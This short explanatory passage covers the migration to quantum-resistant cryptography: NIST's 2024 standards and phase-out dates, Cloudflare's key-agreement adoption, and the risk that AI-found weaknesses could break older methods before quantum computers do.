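The US standards agency NIST published its first three standards for resisting quantum attacks in August 2024. It proposed discouraging the old methods after 2030 and banning them after 2035. Encryption has switched to the new methods faster than signatures have. By late 2025, more than half of people's web traffic through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used the new methods to agree on keys, but most websites still proved their identity with old signatures. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make NIST's dates look too late, because AI may break the old methods before a quantum computer does.

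Governments could slow quantum computing fairly easily, because the most advanced machines are expensive and few organisations can build them. But governments also want to use the machines to break codes, and slowing their development would delay useful work in chemistry and materials. Finishing the move to quantum-resistant encryption would remove most of the danger without those losses. It would also protect against AI attacks on the old methods, unless AI can break the new ones too.
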